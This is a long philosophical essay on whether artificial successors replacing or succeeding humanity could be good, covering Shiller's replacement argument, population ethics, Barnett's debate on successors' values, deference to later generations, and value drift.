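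Comparing the welfare of different kinds of creature is very hard. Plato argued that the philosopher has tried both intellectual and sensual pleasures and prefers the intellectual ones, so we should trust his verdict. Sidgwick replied that the philosopher may simply be bad at enjoying the sensual ones. A human who is sure that novels are better than any pleasure an ape gets from eating figs is in a weaker position than Plato's philosopher, because the human has never been an ape. Successors who were sure that their lives were better than ours might be in the same position.

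Sidgwick was a hedonist, who thought that only pleasure is good in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a scholar who calls his main argument for this "a mess". But impartiality doesn't depend on hedonism, since a judge could give equal weight to everyone's friendships or satisfied desires instead.

### Shiller's case for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that humanity should eventually make way for artificial creatures with better lives. His argument has five premises:

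1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness and the capacity for happiness.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out the human faults that make lives worse, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody could satisfy.
3. We should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when this costs us comparatively little, even if it changes who those generations are. Shiller calls this the Future Beneficence Principle.
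4. Land, energy and effort are limited, and they would support better lives if they went to artificial creatures instead of humans.
5. Humanity could die out in relative comfort, without much cost to the people alive at the time.

He concludes that once such creatures are possible, we should engineer our own extinction and devote our resources to them.

Shiller defends the Future Beneficence Principle by starting from a weaker one, that we shouldn't benefit ourselves when future generations would lose far more than we gain. Even the weaker principle raises the same puzzle as the meat chickens, which owe their existence to the industry that breeds them. Large choices about energy affect who meets whom and when they have children, so the people alive after a century of heavy pollution would owe their existence to it. If their lives are worth living, the pollution hasn't made them worse off,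 but most people still think it would be wrong.

If it is wrong to make the future worse, Shiller sees no good reason to deny that we should also make it better when we can do so with little sacrifice. People often think lowering someone's well-being is worse than failing to raise it, but this distinction doesn't apply when a choice determines who will exist. Such a choice brings about one group at one level of well-being or a different group at another, without lowering or raising any particular person's well-being. Shiller adds that if harms to the future counted and benefits didn't, we could hardly adopt any major policy, since nearly all of them do some harm in the long run.

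This is a good argument for giving benefits some weight, but it doesn't show that they deserve as much weight as harms. It also jumps from future generations to artificial creatures. Shiller compares replacement to Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should select the child who can expect the best life, and he thinks it doesn't matter morally that the new children would be made of silicon. But parents who choose between embryos will have a human child of their own either way.

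Shiller proposes that humanity go extinct voluntarily, without force or suicide, and he would let anyone who wanted natural children have them. Each generation might be much smaller than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He calls replacement the "good and decent thing" to do, though he doesn't say that refusing would be wrong. But he finds it about as plausible that we should also remove all animal life from Earth, because wild animals suffer so much.

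### Objections to replacement

Shiller considers the objection that imperfections make human lives deeper. He grants that a life without obstacles might be happy but meaningless. However, he doubts that humans have ended up with just the right number of obstacles. People don't teach their children to be bad with money so that they will appreciate financial stability later. If some faults, even a gambling problem, do improve a life, people could build them into their creations.

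Another objection is that we could perfect humans instead. Shiller thinks starting from scratch would probably be easier than repairing human bodies, which didn't evolve to be easy to fix. Perfected humans would still need food and a lot of space.

The last objection he considers is that humans add to the world's diversity, as gorillas and blue whales do. He replies that artificial creatures could vary far more than people do, and that people have destroyed much natural diversity. He also doubts that it is fair to create beings with worse lives for the sake of variety. If the species itself has value, he says, a small number of humans would be enough to preserve it. This is a large concession, because humanity would not be extinct if a few human communities remained.

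Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject something that leads to it:

| The critic's view | What the critic must deny | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can't be conscious, or we could never tell | That we will be able to create minds like ours in every way that matters | Better science might change the answer |
| Humanity has a value that nothing can replace, as Frick and Cohen may allow | That better lives make up for losing humanity | The critic has to explain what this value is |
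| We owe very little to people whose existence depends on our choices | The Future Beneficence Principle | Severe pollution becomes harder to condemn |
| We may favour our own kind, as Williams thinks | That artificial creatures have the same claim on us as human descendants | The critic has to answer the charge of speciesism |
| There is room for both | That limited resources force us to choose | Resources might run short after all |
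| The last generations would find their lives empty, as Scheffler's work suggests | That extinction would cost us comparatively little | Artificial progeny might be enough to give those lives a point |

Shiller discusses the first three of these himself. He calls doubt about machine consciousness "very reasonable", especially doubt about whether we could detect it, but points out that this doubt leaves the moral question open. He also accepts that sceptics may treat his argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions.

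The premise about resources deserves more attention than he gives it. If energy and materials were plentiful, eight billion humans might use only a tiny share, so the artificial creatures would give up very little by keeping everyone.

### Two worlds

Judges who care about everyone's welfare can still disagree about how to add it up. Suppose people must choose between two futures. World A has 10 billion humans, each with a welfare of 5. World B has 100 billion artificial successors, each with a welfare of 4 if they are sentient and 0 if they aren't. The probability that they are sentient is *p*.

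On the *total view*, the better outcome is the one with more welfare overall. World A contains 50 billion units. World B contains 400 billion if the successors are sentient and zero if they aren't, so its expected total is 400*p* billion. That is more than World A's total if *p* is greater than 0.125. So someone who thought the successors had only a one in five chance of being sentient should still choose World B.

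That calculation assumes sentient successors would have good lives. If there were a one in four chance that their welfare would be −4 instead, World B's expected total would be only 200*p* billion, and *p* would have to be greater than 0.25.

Sidgwick held the total view. He thought a population should keep growing even after average happiness starts to fall, as long as the newcomers add more happiness than everyone else loses. On this view, a large enough population can make up for almost any loss in quality of life. Successors with a welfare of 0.01 each would be better than World A if there were more than five trillion of them. Derek Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion.

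On the total view, quality of life can also outweigh numbers. Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being that gets so much more out of any resource than people do that the total is highest if it receives everything. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a critique of utilitarianism, warns that AIs could become utility monsters. It describes a compromise by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom in which such beings receive 99.99% of resources and humans keep the rest. If the resources for World A and World B were divided this way, and each population shrank in proportion, there would still be a million humans, and the total would fall from 400 billion to about 399.97 billion. The total view therefore favours complete replacement here, but only by a very small margin.

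On the *average view*, the better outcome is the one with higher welfare per individual. World A is now better, by 5 to 4, even if the successors are certainly sentient. This view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion but has other strange results. If ten people are in agony at −10, it implies that adding an eleventh person in agony at −9 improves the outcome, because the average rises.

The result also depends on whose welfare goes into the average. Suppose 100 billion people have already lived, with an average welfare of 2. Adding World A brings the average for all of history to about 2.3, while adding World B with sentient successors brings it to 3. World B then wins because it adds more lives that are better than those that came before.

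*Person-affecting views* hold that an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone. On a strict version that counts only people who already exist, the successors' 400 billion units add nothing, because the successors don't exist yet. Replacement can then only make things worse, since it may distress people alive now or frustrate their plans and gives them nothing in return. This view differs from valuing the human species for its own sake. Someone who valued the species in that way might delay a cure for ageing by a century, letting billions of people die, to make extinction one percentage point less likely, while someone who counted only existing people would probably want the cure.

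The strict version counts only the welfare of people who already exist, so it also excludes human descendants not yet born. This is awkward, because it means that polluting the world of people born in 2200 is not bad for anyone who counts. Many philosophers therefore prefer weaker versions, which give some weight to people who will exist whatever we choose.

AI Frontiers recommends a compromise called Eigenism, in which each person's concern for another's welfare depends on how closely connected they are. This is a form of partiality, but strangers still count for something. If we give sentient successors a fixed fraction of the weight we give humans, the two worlds are equal when that fraction is one eighth. AI Frontiers expects Eigenism not to recommend replacement, but if the weights simply multiply welfare, that depends on the successors' weight, population and welfare. Even at a weight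 of one hundredth, more than 1.25 trillion successors with a welfare of 4 would outweigh World A.

### Whether successors need to want what we want

Total utilitarians think we should bring about as much total welfare as possible, so they care whether the successors in World B can feel and how well their lives go. But the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that total utilitarianism gives no clear reason to prefer successors who share human preferences.

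Sharing our preferences could still matter indirectly, if it made successors more likely to be conscious or to create happy beings. Barnett doubts it would do either. He thinks consciousness probably arises in many kinds of complex mind, since octopuses and humans both seem to have it even though their last common ancestor was a very simple worm. He also thinks an odd goal doesn't make a life worthless. A person may get real satisfaction from a luxury watch, and a conscious AI might get as much from making paperclips.

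As for creating happy beings, Barnett points out that few humans are total utilitarians. When people breed large numbers of sentient creatures, they usually do so for food, and most people would rather preserve a wilderness than fill it with computers running happy minds. AIs that learned from human writing would probably pick up many human moral ideas, and some might care more about total welfare than we do. He concludes that successors who don't share our preferences could be better or worse by this standard, and that the expected difference may be roughly zero. He does think shared preferences matter a great deal for people alive today, since most of them want to stay alive.

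One critic answered with a toy model. Suppose there are a million possible values, and humans hold a thousand of them, including the utilitarian one. If successors inherit the same thousand values and give each an equal share of resources, the utilitarian value gets one thousandth. If their values are instead drawn at random from the whole million, its expected share is only one millionth. So a utilitarian should strongly prefer successors who share our values, even though most of those values aren't utilitarian.

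The model works, but nearly all the difference between human-like successors and AIs comes from the random draw. If AIs that learned from human writing drew their values from a pool of two thousand that included all the human ones, the utilitarian value's expected share would be one two-thousandth. Human-like successors would then be twice as good as the AIs, not a thousand times as good. Nobody knows which pool is closer to the truth.

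Barnett replied that the same reasoning should make utilitarians afraid of their own grandchildren, since hardly anyone was a utilitarian a thousand years ago and the view could easily disappear again. The critic was less worried about grandchildren because they will share much more of our background than AIs will. This is a fair answer if background is what makes people care about welfare, but it implies that being human isn't enough.

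Another critic objected to Barnett that deliberately using resources to create excellent lives will probably produce far more welfare than ordinary economic activity does as a side effect. The future's value might then depend mostly on the few who try to do this, and the critic expected thoughtful humans to be more likely than AIs to be among them. Barnett answered that an AI that makes itself happy for selfish reasons adds as much welfare as one that makes another AI equally happy out of kindness. That is true when the amounts are equal, but the critic's point was that someone trying to create happy beings will probably create many more of them.

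A third reply was that humans who stay in control can still hand over to AIs later if that turns out to be a good idea, but control is hard to regain once lost. Barnett objected that waiting has a downside too, because everyone alive now will die and leave the world to new people anyway. He also thought the reply relied on humans choosing well. It relies on that only a little, because even a small chance that they would choose well is worth something if giving up control is irreversible and we don't know where it leads.

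### Successors who feel nothing

If welfare requires feeling and the successors aren't sentient, World B's total is zero on all the views about welfare. Some philosophers think a world like that could still have value.

In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) propose artificial successors as insurance against human extinction, in case the climate becomes unlivable or an incurable virus spreads. They take the idea partly from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother hopes that a robot will learn to take the place of her dying daughter. Robots could study particular people and copy their knowledge, manners and affections. Lavazza and Vilaça would prefer conscious successors but suspect we won't know how to make them in time.

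Lavazza and Vilaça agree that sentient beings are the main source of value in the universe, so losing them all would be terrible. But they think unconscious robot successors would preserve part of what we value. These robots might behave morally, for example by accepting damage in order to help another. They might also restart life from chemicals, or speed up the evolution of simple organisms, until there were conscious beings again. Lavazza and Vilaça say these successors would have "intermediate" value, more than a mere tool but less than a sentient being.

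In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Erler (2024) doubts that a world of unconscious successors would have much value. He asks how many of us would want extra years of life if we had to spend them like sleepwalkers, completely unaware of what we were doing. We might write a great novel in that state, but neither we nor anyone else would ever consciously read it. He then imagines a world of unconscious systems like AlphaZero, the program that taught itself to play chess and Go, advancing science and culture with nobody conscious of it. He thinks we have much stronger reasons to create conscious successors.

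In their reply, *That’s Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* (2024), Lavazza and Vilaça concede that a pure "zombie" AI, which carries out orders without consciousness, would not preserve the value that human beings have. They put more weight on successors' potential to look after human heritage and create new life that might become conscious. They also suggest research on hybrids of digital devices and living brain tissue, which might bring us closer to successors that can feel.

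This is a better argument than the one about moral behaviour. A robot that might bring back conscious life is valuable in much the same way as a seed bank, whereas a robot that sacrifices an arm to save another robot hasn't spared anyone any pain if neither can feel. If unconscious successors had a one in a hundred chance of eventually producing a population like World A, their expected value would be 0.5 billion units. That is far less than the value of World A but more than that of an empty planet, provided the new lives would be good.

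Sidgwick would have agreed with Erler. He couldn't see how the movements of matter, apart from any consciousness, could be good or bad in themselves. His student G. E. Moore argued instead that a beautiful world would be better than an ugly one even if nobody ever saw either. Someone who shares Moore's intuition could find some value in the AlphaZero world, but that value is hard to weigh against lives that somebody enjoys.

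### Nobody at the universe's point of view

Bernard Williams's claim that the universe has no point of view also counts against Sidgwick's phrase. Modern utilitarians often speak instead of an ideal observer, an imagined being who knows everything and cares equally about everyone. Williams says that taking on every creature's suffering in this way, even for a few seconds, would be "an unendurable nightmare", and he thinks that anyone who really acted on it would destroy the planet if they could.

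But he chooses a simple version of the observer, one who cares only about suffering. An observer who also registered every creature's pleasure might want to keep the planet. Impartiality also doesn't require anyone to feel what everyone else feels. A health official deciding where to send vaccines can give a stranger's measles as much weight as her own son's without feeling what either of them feels.

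An impartialist can also weigh everyone's good equally without believing that the universe has a point of view. Sidgwick introduced the phrase "the point of view of the universe" with an apologetic "if I may say so". Shortform's description of a book on Sidgwick by Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer calls the phrase a metaphor for the claim that one individual's good is no more important than any other's.

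Williams can still ask why anyone should accept equal weight. Sidgwick answers that it is self-evident, but it isn't self-evident to Williams, who regards sympathy for other creatures as one part of a human outlook, alongside loyalty to one's own kind. If he is right, impartiality has no authority over predecessors who don't value it.

Williams (2009) raises a different difficulty in *The point of view of the universe*, an essay on Sidgwick. He argues that taking up that point of view separates a person's theory from the dispositions that make them who they are. A father who loves his daughter can't easily think of his love as a useful habit that happens to promote total welfare. This would be a much greater problem for parents whom Shiller had asked to be content with artificial grandchildren than for someone looking back at human evolution, who can compare the lives of apes and humans without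 giving up anything they love.

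## Leaving the verdict to the successors

People who can't agree on a standard for judging a succession could leave the judgment to the successors. A succession would then count as good if those who came later judge that it turned out well. Human evolution easily passes this test, since most people are glad that humans exist.

### The case for deference

Successors know things their predecessors could only guess. In *Sex in Education* (1873), the Boston physician Edward Clarke warned that college study could ruin young women's health and leave them unable to have children. Twelve years later, an association of women graduates published a survey of about seven hundred of them, and more than three quarters reported good health. These women were in a far better position than Clarke to say what college had done to them. Earlier generations have made many such mistakes, and some, like Aristotle's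 defence of slavery, were much worse.

Successors also have to live with the result. A man may dislike the house his granddaughter has bought, but she has to live in it and keep it heated.

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin applies a similar idea to raising children. Howard (2015) explains in *Transforming Others* that Dworkin sees parents' restrictions as a wager that the child will later recognise their wisdom. Parents who make a boy practise the piano can't get his agreement now, but they can try to act in ways he will eventually endorse. This approach is especially attractive when people disagree about what kind of life is best, because the parents only have to predict what the boy will think. Endorsing a decision is more than liking how it turned out. If a father bets his daughter's college fund on slot machines and wins, she may enjoy the money and still think he was mad to do it.

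In Quillette, Robin Hanson pleads with people to show artificial successors similar respect and let them choose what they will become. He expects them to spread through a vast space of possible minds and create kinds more spectacular than ours. He thinks people who would permit only fully "aligned" AIs are asking for minds that stay enslaved forever.

But an AI can't be set free before it exists. Someone has to decide how to build and train it, and those decisions influence what it later chooses. Carlsmith points out that developers can't leave an AI's values to nature, because no default is natural enough to treat as sacred. Hanson welcomes the culture that people are passing on to AIs, so his plea to set them free is mainly an objection to permanent control.

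### Lewis's warning

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis imagines that science eventually allows one generation to decide what all later people will be like. Every generation has some power over the next, because it shapes the world its children grow up in. But this "one dominant age", perhaps in the hundredth century, would also free itself from its ancestors' influence, and a few hundred "conditioners" would decide the nature of all its descendants. Lewis concludes that these descendants would be weaker than their ancestors, even if they owned wonderful machines, because the conditioners would have settled in advance how people would use those machines.

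Lewis doesn't object to teaching children values. He believes in an objective moral law, which he calls the Tao, that binds teachers as much as pupils. He compares a Roman father who sincerely tells his son that it is sweet to die for one's country to an old bird teaching a young one to fly. A father who says this without believing it, because it is useful for his son to believe it, is like a poultry-keeper, who raises birds for purposes they know nothing about. The conditioners would all be like the poultry-keeper, because they would see conscience as one more thing to manufacture.

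Carlsmith denies that this would make later people slaves. Suppose someone creates Bob, who loves joy, and knows that Bob will receive a machine that can make either joy or paperclips. Bob will choose joy, as his creator foresaw. But nobody has chained him or altered his mind against his will, and he can think about the choice for as long as he likes. Similarly, if you learned that a powerful being had created you because you would want to pursue your present career, you would be just as free to resign as before.

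Carlsmith also thinks Lewis's argument condemns too much, because it implies that if there is no Tao, parents who teach a toddler to share are poultry-keepers too. They can't avoid this by respecting the toddler's existing values, because those are still forming.

These are good replies to the charge of slavery, but Lewis also feared that the conditioners would ruin something precious, and Carlsmith takes that very seriously. People born later might never correct the mistake, because they might not want to. Lewis's warning is therefore a good reason to leave later generations room to change. It is also a reason to distrust their approval, since skilled conditioners would produce people who approved of the conditioning.

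### Why gladness shows so little

This effect can occur without Conditioners. Carlsmith's point about the Greeks, that almost anyone is glad to have been given the values they have, applies to any being. If people somehow created beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, those beings would be glad nobody had made them kinder, because kinder beings would cause less suffering. But their gladness would not make the outcome good.

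Being glad, in this sense, means preferring that things happened as they did. It doesn't require feeling happy. Beings who maximised suffering could constantly torture one another, hate it, and still be glad they were created that way.

Suppose a succession is equally likely to have turned out well or badly by some standard we care about. The successors have a 99% chance of being glad they were made as they were if it turned out well, and a 98% chance if it turned out badly. Learning that they are glad raises the probability that it turned out well from 50% to only about 50.3% (0.99 / (0.99 + 0.98)). Learning that they wish they had been made differently raises the probability that it turned out badly from 50% to about 67% (0.02 / (0.01 + 0.02)). These numbers are invented, but regret is more informative than gladness whenever nearly everyone is glad either way.

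### The girl of fourteen

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a fourteen-year-old girl who decides to have a child. Because she is so young, she gives the child a bad start in life. If she had waited several years, she could have given a child a much better start.

If she had waited, a different egg and sperm would have produced a different child, and the child she has would never have existed. That child's life is hard in some ways but worth living, so her decision wasn't worse for the child. Yet most people think she had good reason to wait. This is the *non-identity problem*, which a century of pollution also raises. Parfit proposed that when the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live have a lower quality of life than the others would have had. This explains why waiting would have been better without claiming that anyone in particular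 was harmed.

Years later, the mother loves her child and can't wish that she had waited. The philosopher R. Jay Wallace explains why in his book *The View from Here*, and his *Précis of The View from Here* (2016) calls the process the "affirmation dynamic". If we are unconditionally attached to a person or a project, we are committed to affirming whatever was necessary for them to exist. The mother's love therefore commits her to affirming her decision, but it doesn't justify the decision after the fact.

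Thomas Nagel's review of the book in the London Review of Books describes a case that makes this clearer. A friend breaks his promise to drive you to the airport, so you miss a flight that crashes and kills everyone on board. You can't regret that he let you down, but he should still have kept his promise. We also don't have to affirm the causes of everything we celebrate. A father may admire the firefighter who saved his children and still deeply regret the carelessness that started the fire, because he would rather there had been no fire to save them from.

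Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, points out that the girl would have been glad either way. If she had waited until her twenties, she would have had another child, Tommy, and been glad she waited. Comparing how glad she would be in each case doesn't help. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and is barely making ends meet. A fifth child would make the whole family considerably worse off. If Mary has one anyway, she will find it unbearable to think of that child not existing, whereas if she doesn't, she will be only mildly glad that she was sensible. The stronger feeling comes from love and doesn't show that she should have a fifth child.

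Successors are in much the same position as the girl's child. Different paths of evolution or design would have produced different successors, so the ones who exist can rarely say that another path would have been better for them. They may love their civilisation intensely, but the members of a much better civilisation that never came about might have loved theirs intensely too.

Wallace's argument also applies to much earlier events. Suppose that a pointless war drove a woman's great-grandmother into a refugee camp, where she met her future husband. Anyone who loves the woman unconditionally is then committed to affirming the war. Wallace accepts this conclusion, which he calls a modest form of nihilism. Nagel finds it extravagant and proposes something like a statute of limitations, under which we can take much of the past as given without affirming or regretting it.

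Neither view makes human gladness good evidence that human evolution was a good thing. If Wallace is right, loving one another may commit us to affirming terrible things, including the loss of the mammoths if our existence depended on it. Since we can affirm a disaster in this way, our affirming something doesn't show that it was good. If Nagel is right, our gladness probably doesn't extend to events millions of years ago, so it isn't a verdict on human evolution.

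Wallace also discusses an artist, loosely based on Gauguin, who abandons his family in France and does his best work in the South Seas. Wallace thinks the artist should be deeply ambivalent about leaving. He can't simply regret it, because his life's work depends on it, but he isn't entitled to simply affirm it, because the family he wronged still has a claim against him. The teenage mother is different because her child, who would have had the complaint, is glad to be alive. Humans who owe their way of life to cleared forests are more like the artist, because chimpanzees are still losing those forests, and a verdict that only the successors deliver leaves the chimpanzees out.

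### Consulting every possible successor

Howard retells a story about an old clown from the Fratellini family, who said on French television that his father, "bless him", had broken his legs so that he would walk comically. Even if the father could have predicted this gratitude, he was obviously wrong to do it.

Howard thinks the mistake is to consider only one possible future. Parents should also ask how their child would feel if they chose differently. With sound legs, the boy might have become a clown or a baker and been glad that nobody had injured him. Breaking his legs also left him with far fewer options, so his later gratitude may have been a way of coping. The philosopher Jon Elster calls such attitudes adaptive preferences, because people unconsciously come to prefer what is still available to them. Observers can find it hard to tell these preferences apart from real satisfaction.

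Harman trusts gladness more than Howard does. She thinks it is usually decent evidence, as when she predicts she will be glad tomorrow if she works on a paper tonight instead of seeing a film. But it isn't good evidence when it comes from love for particular people, or from an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. Successors will usually have both reasons to be glad, so Harman wouldn't put much weight on their gladness either.

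Comparing possible futures is also harder with successors than with the clown, because each future contains different beings. Suppose we could create a civilisation of scientists, one of monks, or one of beings who maximise suffering. Each might prefer its own future. The scientists and monks would probably form a majority that ranks the suffering-maximisers last, but consulting ten other possible kinds of suffering-maximiser would reverse that majority. Someone has to decide which possible successors to consult, and that person will probably rely on their own values.

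### Whether predecessors can judge at all

A stronger argument for deference is that predecessors can't judge their successors. In *Posthuman Life* (2014), the philosopher David Roden argues that we can't evaluate posthumans before they exist. He uses the term for descendants of humans, biological or artificial, that technology has changed so much that they no longer belong to human society. They might be so different from us that our concepts would be of little use for understanding their lives. Since our own technology might produce them, he thinks we have an interest in finding out what they would be like. We may only be able to find out by making posthumans or becoming them, so he rejects a blanket policy of precaution.

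If Roden is right that we can't evaluate posthumans, we can't say in advance that making them would be good either. Curiosity alone is also a weak reason to do something we may be unable to undo. Wanting to know whether an unfamiliar mushroom is poisonous doesn't justify feeding it to other people.

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams defends a different kind of restraint, which he calls the *relativism of distance*. A way of life is a real option for us if we could adopt it without losing our grip on reality. The lives of a Bronze Age chief and a medieval samurai are not real options today, because the societies that made them possible are gone. Williams thinks we can reflect on such distant outlooks without judging them right or wrong, although he allows that questions of justice may be an exception.

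He similarly concludes that we should avoid fixing particular values in future societies. To be confident in making later generations share our values, we would have to believe that those values are objective, and he thinks that belief is mistaken. Lewis also thinks that only an objective morality could justify shaping later people's values, but he believes there is one.

Williams still wants us to leave later people the resources for an adequate life, so he must think some futures would be worse than others. His distinction also concerns whether we could adopt an outlook, and a parent who could never adopt the outlook of a violent cult can still have good reasons to keep a child away from it.

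The third argument concerns intelligence. Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that it would be very hard to give sensible instructions to an AI as far above us in intelligence as we are above ants. He imagines humans whose purpose is to serve ants. In one story, the humans get great satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they cover much of the land with anteater farms to have more to kill. They release each anteater beside a colony and spear it, sometimes after it has eaten a lot of ants. The ants couldn't have forbidden this in advance because they have no concept of an anteater farm.

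In another story, a council of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they understood space travel. Conitzer doubts that this question has an answer, for much the same reason that it is hard to say what an ape would want if it were more intelligent.

These stories show why giving instructions is hard, but they don't show that ants can't have a stake in the result. Conitzer says that if the ants understood the farms, they would consider the farms worse than having no humans around at all. Similarly, a diner who knows no chemistry can't list every poison the cook must avoid, but can still reasonably want not to be poisoned.

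We can judge some futures without knowing their details. Suppose all we know about some future beings is that they are in constant agony, that they hate it, and that nothing good comes of it. We can call that future bad without knowing what their bodies or culture are like. Roden could reply that minds so unlike ours might not feel anything we would recognise as agony. If so, our judgement doesn't apply to them, but it is still correct about any beings who do feel it.

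A future that contains a known evil is harder to judge when we don't understand much of the rest of it, because we might have missed some great good. But if we have to choose between two equally mysterious futures, and we know only that one contains constant agony, we have a reason to choose the other.

Judgements like this probably wouldn't help us choose between two civilisations that were both free of misery and devoted to arts we couldn't follow.

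### What successors could tell us

Harman explains why we should trust later people more about facts than about preferences. Beliefs always aim at the truth, so we can treat a later person with better information as an expert. Preferences don't all aim at one thing, because what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom we love, and that changes.

Successors are valuable witnesses to their own lives because they know a great deal about those lives that nobody else does. They can tell us whether they are in pain or lonely, and whether the benefits their predecessors hoped for ever arrived. Their reports can still be wrong, since they may have adapted to bad conditions or have a reason to flatter whoever is asking.

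Howard and Harman discuss hearing parents deciding whether to give their deaf baby a cochlear implant, a device that can provide some access to sound. Howard thinks the parents can learn from deaf adults what being deaf is like. Many of these adults value friendships and a culture that have no equivalent in the hearing world, and they are glad that nobody "cured" them. Harman accepts that their gladness is reasonable but still thinks that being deaf is worse and that the parents should therefore choose the implant. Howard doubts that it is worse, so the two weigh the same reports differently.

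The same limit applies to successors who say that their values are better than ours. Neither their gladness nor their confidence shows that they are right. If they have good arguments, we should consider them as we would anyone else's, and the same goes for arguments from AIs that we had asked to reflect for us. But any reason to change our minds would come from the arguments themselves, not from who made them.

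The women's survey could show that Clarke was wrong about their health, but not whether they were right to want a college education if it meant having fewer children. Clarke died in 1877, eight years before the survey appeared, so he could not answer them.

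## Do values improve across generations or only change?

Edward Clarke's successors differed from him in their values as well as their opinions about health. Suppose he had known only that later Americans would care less than he did about women having many children. Whether he should have taken that as bad news depends on how values usually change.

If values tend to improve across generations, successors who disagree with their predecessors have often corrected a mistake, so predecessors have some reason to trust them. But disagreement is no sign of a correction if it comes from *value drift*, which is change in values that better reasons or knowledge did not cause. Predecessors have no more reason to welcome value drift than a cook has to welcome random changes to a recipe.

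### Hanson's case for drift

Robin Hanson's prediction that human values will change greatly even without AI rests on three assumptions, which he sets out in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*:

1. Humans are culturally very flexible, as anthropologists have found.
2. Cultures have changed greatly over the last 100,000 years, at a pace that roughly follows technology and the economy.
3. Technology and the economy will probably change more than fifty times as fast within the next century or so.

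At fifty times the present pace, two years would bring as much change as a century does now. People might then live alongside descendants who were more powerful than they were and whose values they found bizarre. The third assumption is the least certain. Without it, the same change could still happen, but too slowly for anyone alive today to see the result.

A change in values is drift only if reasons didn't cause it, so Hanson's argument also depends on his claim that reasoning had little to do with past changes. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz paraphrases several conversations in which Hanson defends this claim. Hanson's theory is that selection spreads the cultures whose values suit their circumstances. Farming rewarded obedience and hierarchy. Wealth has since weakened those pressures, and Hanson thinks people now live like farmers at work and like foragers at home. He adds that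 most people just go along with the world around them.

Katja Grace suggested to Hanson that a core of human values, such as enjoying happiness, has hardly changed. He answered that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do, and that people can't reliably tell which of their values are the core ones. Someone might not mind losing a particular song if hip hop survived, or losing hip hop if music survived. He saw no principle for deciding where to stop. The amount of drift therefore depends partly on how abstractly we describe a value. A Roman at the gladiator games and a modern football fan disagree about killing, but both enjoy watching a contest.

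The writer Zvi Mowshowitz told Hanson that an average ancient Greek or Egyptian would get over the shock of our world and approve of much of it. Hanson replied by listing things they would dislike, including our neglect of their gods, disrespect for elders and promiscuity. Mowshowitz thought people who had worshipped Apollo for practical benefits would stop minding the neglect once they saw that the benefits no longer depended on him. This is plausible for a farmer who wanted a good harvest, but less so for someone who thought gods deserved honour.

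Carlsmith replies that if Hanson is right, we have a reason to worry about all our descendants, human or artificial. We could act on that worry without fixing today's values forever, by leaving room for changes we would endorse after thinking them through.

Hanson fears that a civilisation that tries to control its descendants will never leave its own solar system. One participant in an online discussion of his view hoped that people could learn to judge which directions of value drift are desirable before allowing much of it, and replied that a delay of a million years is very different from a delay of a billion. But anyone who wants to steer values needs some way to tell improvement from mere change, and history is the obvious place to look for one.

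### Why looking back cannot settle it

People who believe in moral progress usually point to past practices that we now think were wrong, such as keeping slaves and burning cats alive for fun. In *Whither Moral Progress?* (2008), Yudkowsky discusses the objection that values changing at random would also seem to have been approaching ours.

To see why, represent a single value as a number, and let each generation toss a coin to decide whether to move it up or down by a step of size *s*. After *t* generations, the distance from the starting point is the sum of *t* moves. Squaring this sum gives *t* terms equal to *s*², plus a lot of products of two different moves. These products are positive as often as they are negative, because the tosses are independent, so they average out to zero. The average squared distance is therefore *ts*², and the typical distance is its square root:

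typical distance = *s*√*t*

With steps of 0.05, the typical distance is 0.25 after 25 steps and 0.5 after 100. The same formula works backwards from the present, so it also gives the typical distance to our ancestors' values.

| Generation | Typical distance from the values of generation 0 | Typical distance from the values of generation 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 50 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
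| 75 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0 |

Generation 100 looks back on a long improvement that ends with itself, but generation 0 would consider the same history a long decline if it could see it.

A single value would follow these averages only roughly, and might cross its present level several times. With many independent values, the irregularities mostly cancel. With 26 values, the overall distance from the present would typically be about five times (√26) as large as with one, and would shrink much more smoothly as history approached the present. Considering more moral issues can therefore make random change look more like progress.

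If values keep changing, future values would be as far from ours as past values are. Yudkowsky jokes about someone who notices that values have moved closer to present ones over time, and predicts that future values will be even closer to present values than present values are.

*Value evolution*, an online post, goes further and claims that no observation could be evidence that values had improved. It argues that a society that agreed some other values were better would already have adopted them. This is hasty, because people can suspect that they are wrong before they know what is right. Yudkowsky, for example, is unsure about the moral status of chimpanzees, and finds it easy to imagine a later civilisation that counts them as people and condemns ours for letting them die. He admits that being able to imagine this doesn't show that any past change was an improvement.

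### Tests for a direction

In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, Schwitzgebel (2025) outlines a test that doesn't start from our own values. He imagines 26 moral values, each of which a society can hold at any strength from −1 to +1. If the best value for racial equality is +0.8 and societies tend to improve, those near +0.8 should stay there, or return if they stray. He calls such a value magnetic. Societies that start at −0.6 should tend to move upwards, though with setbacks. If societies instead followed a random walk, no value would be especially hard to leave, and different cultures would move in different directions.

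A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested counting how often moral judgements have reversed. If ten changes were each equally likely to go either way, the chance that all ten would go the same way is 1 in 512. The commenter wanted to start as early in history as possible, because a recent change may not have had time to reverse. A count that started in Victorian England, for example, would miss that parts of ancient Greece had accepted some sexual relationships between men that the Victorians punished with prison.

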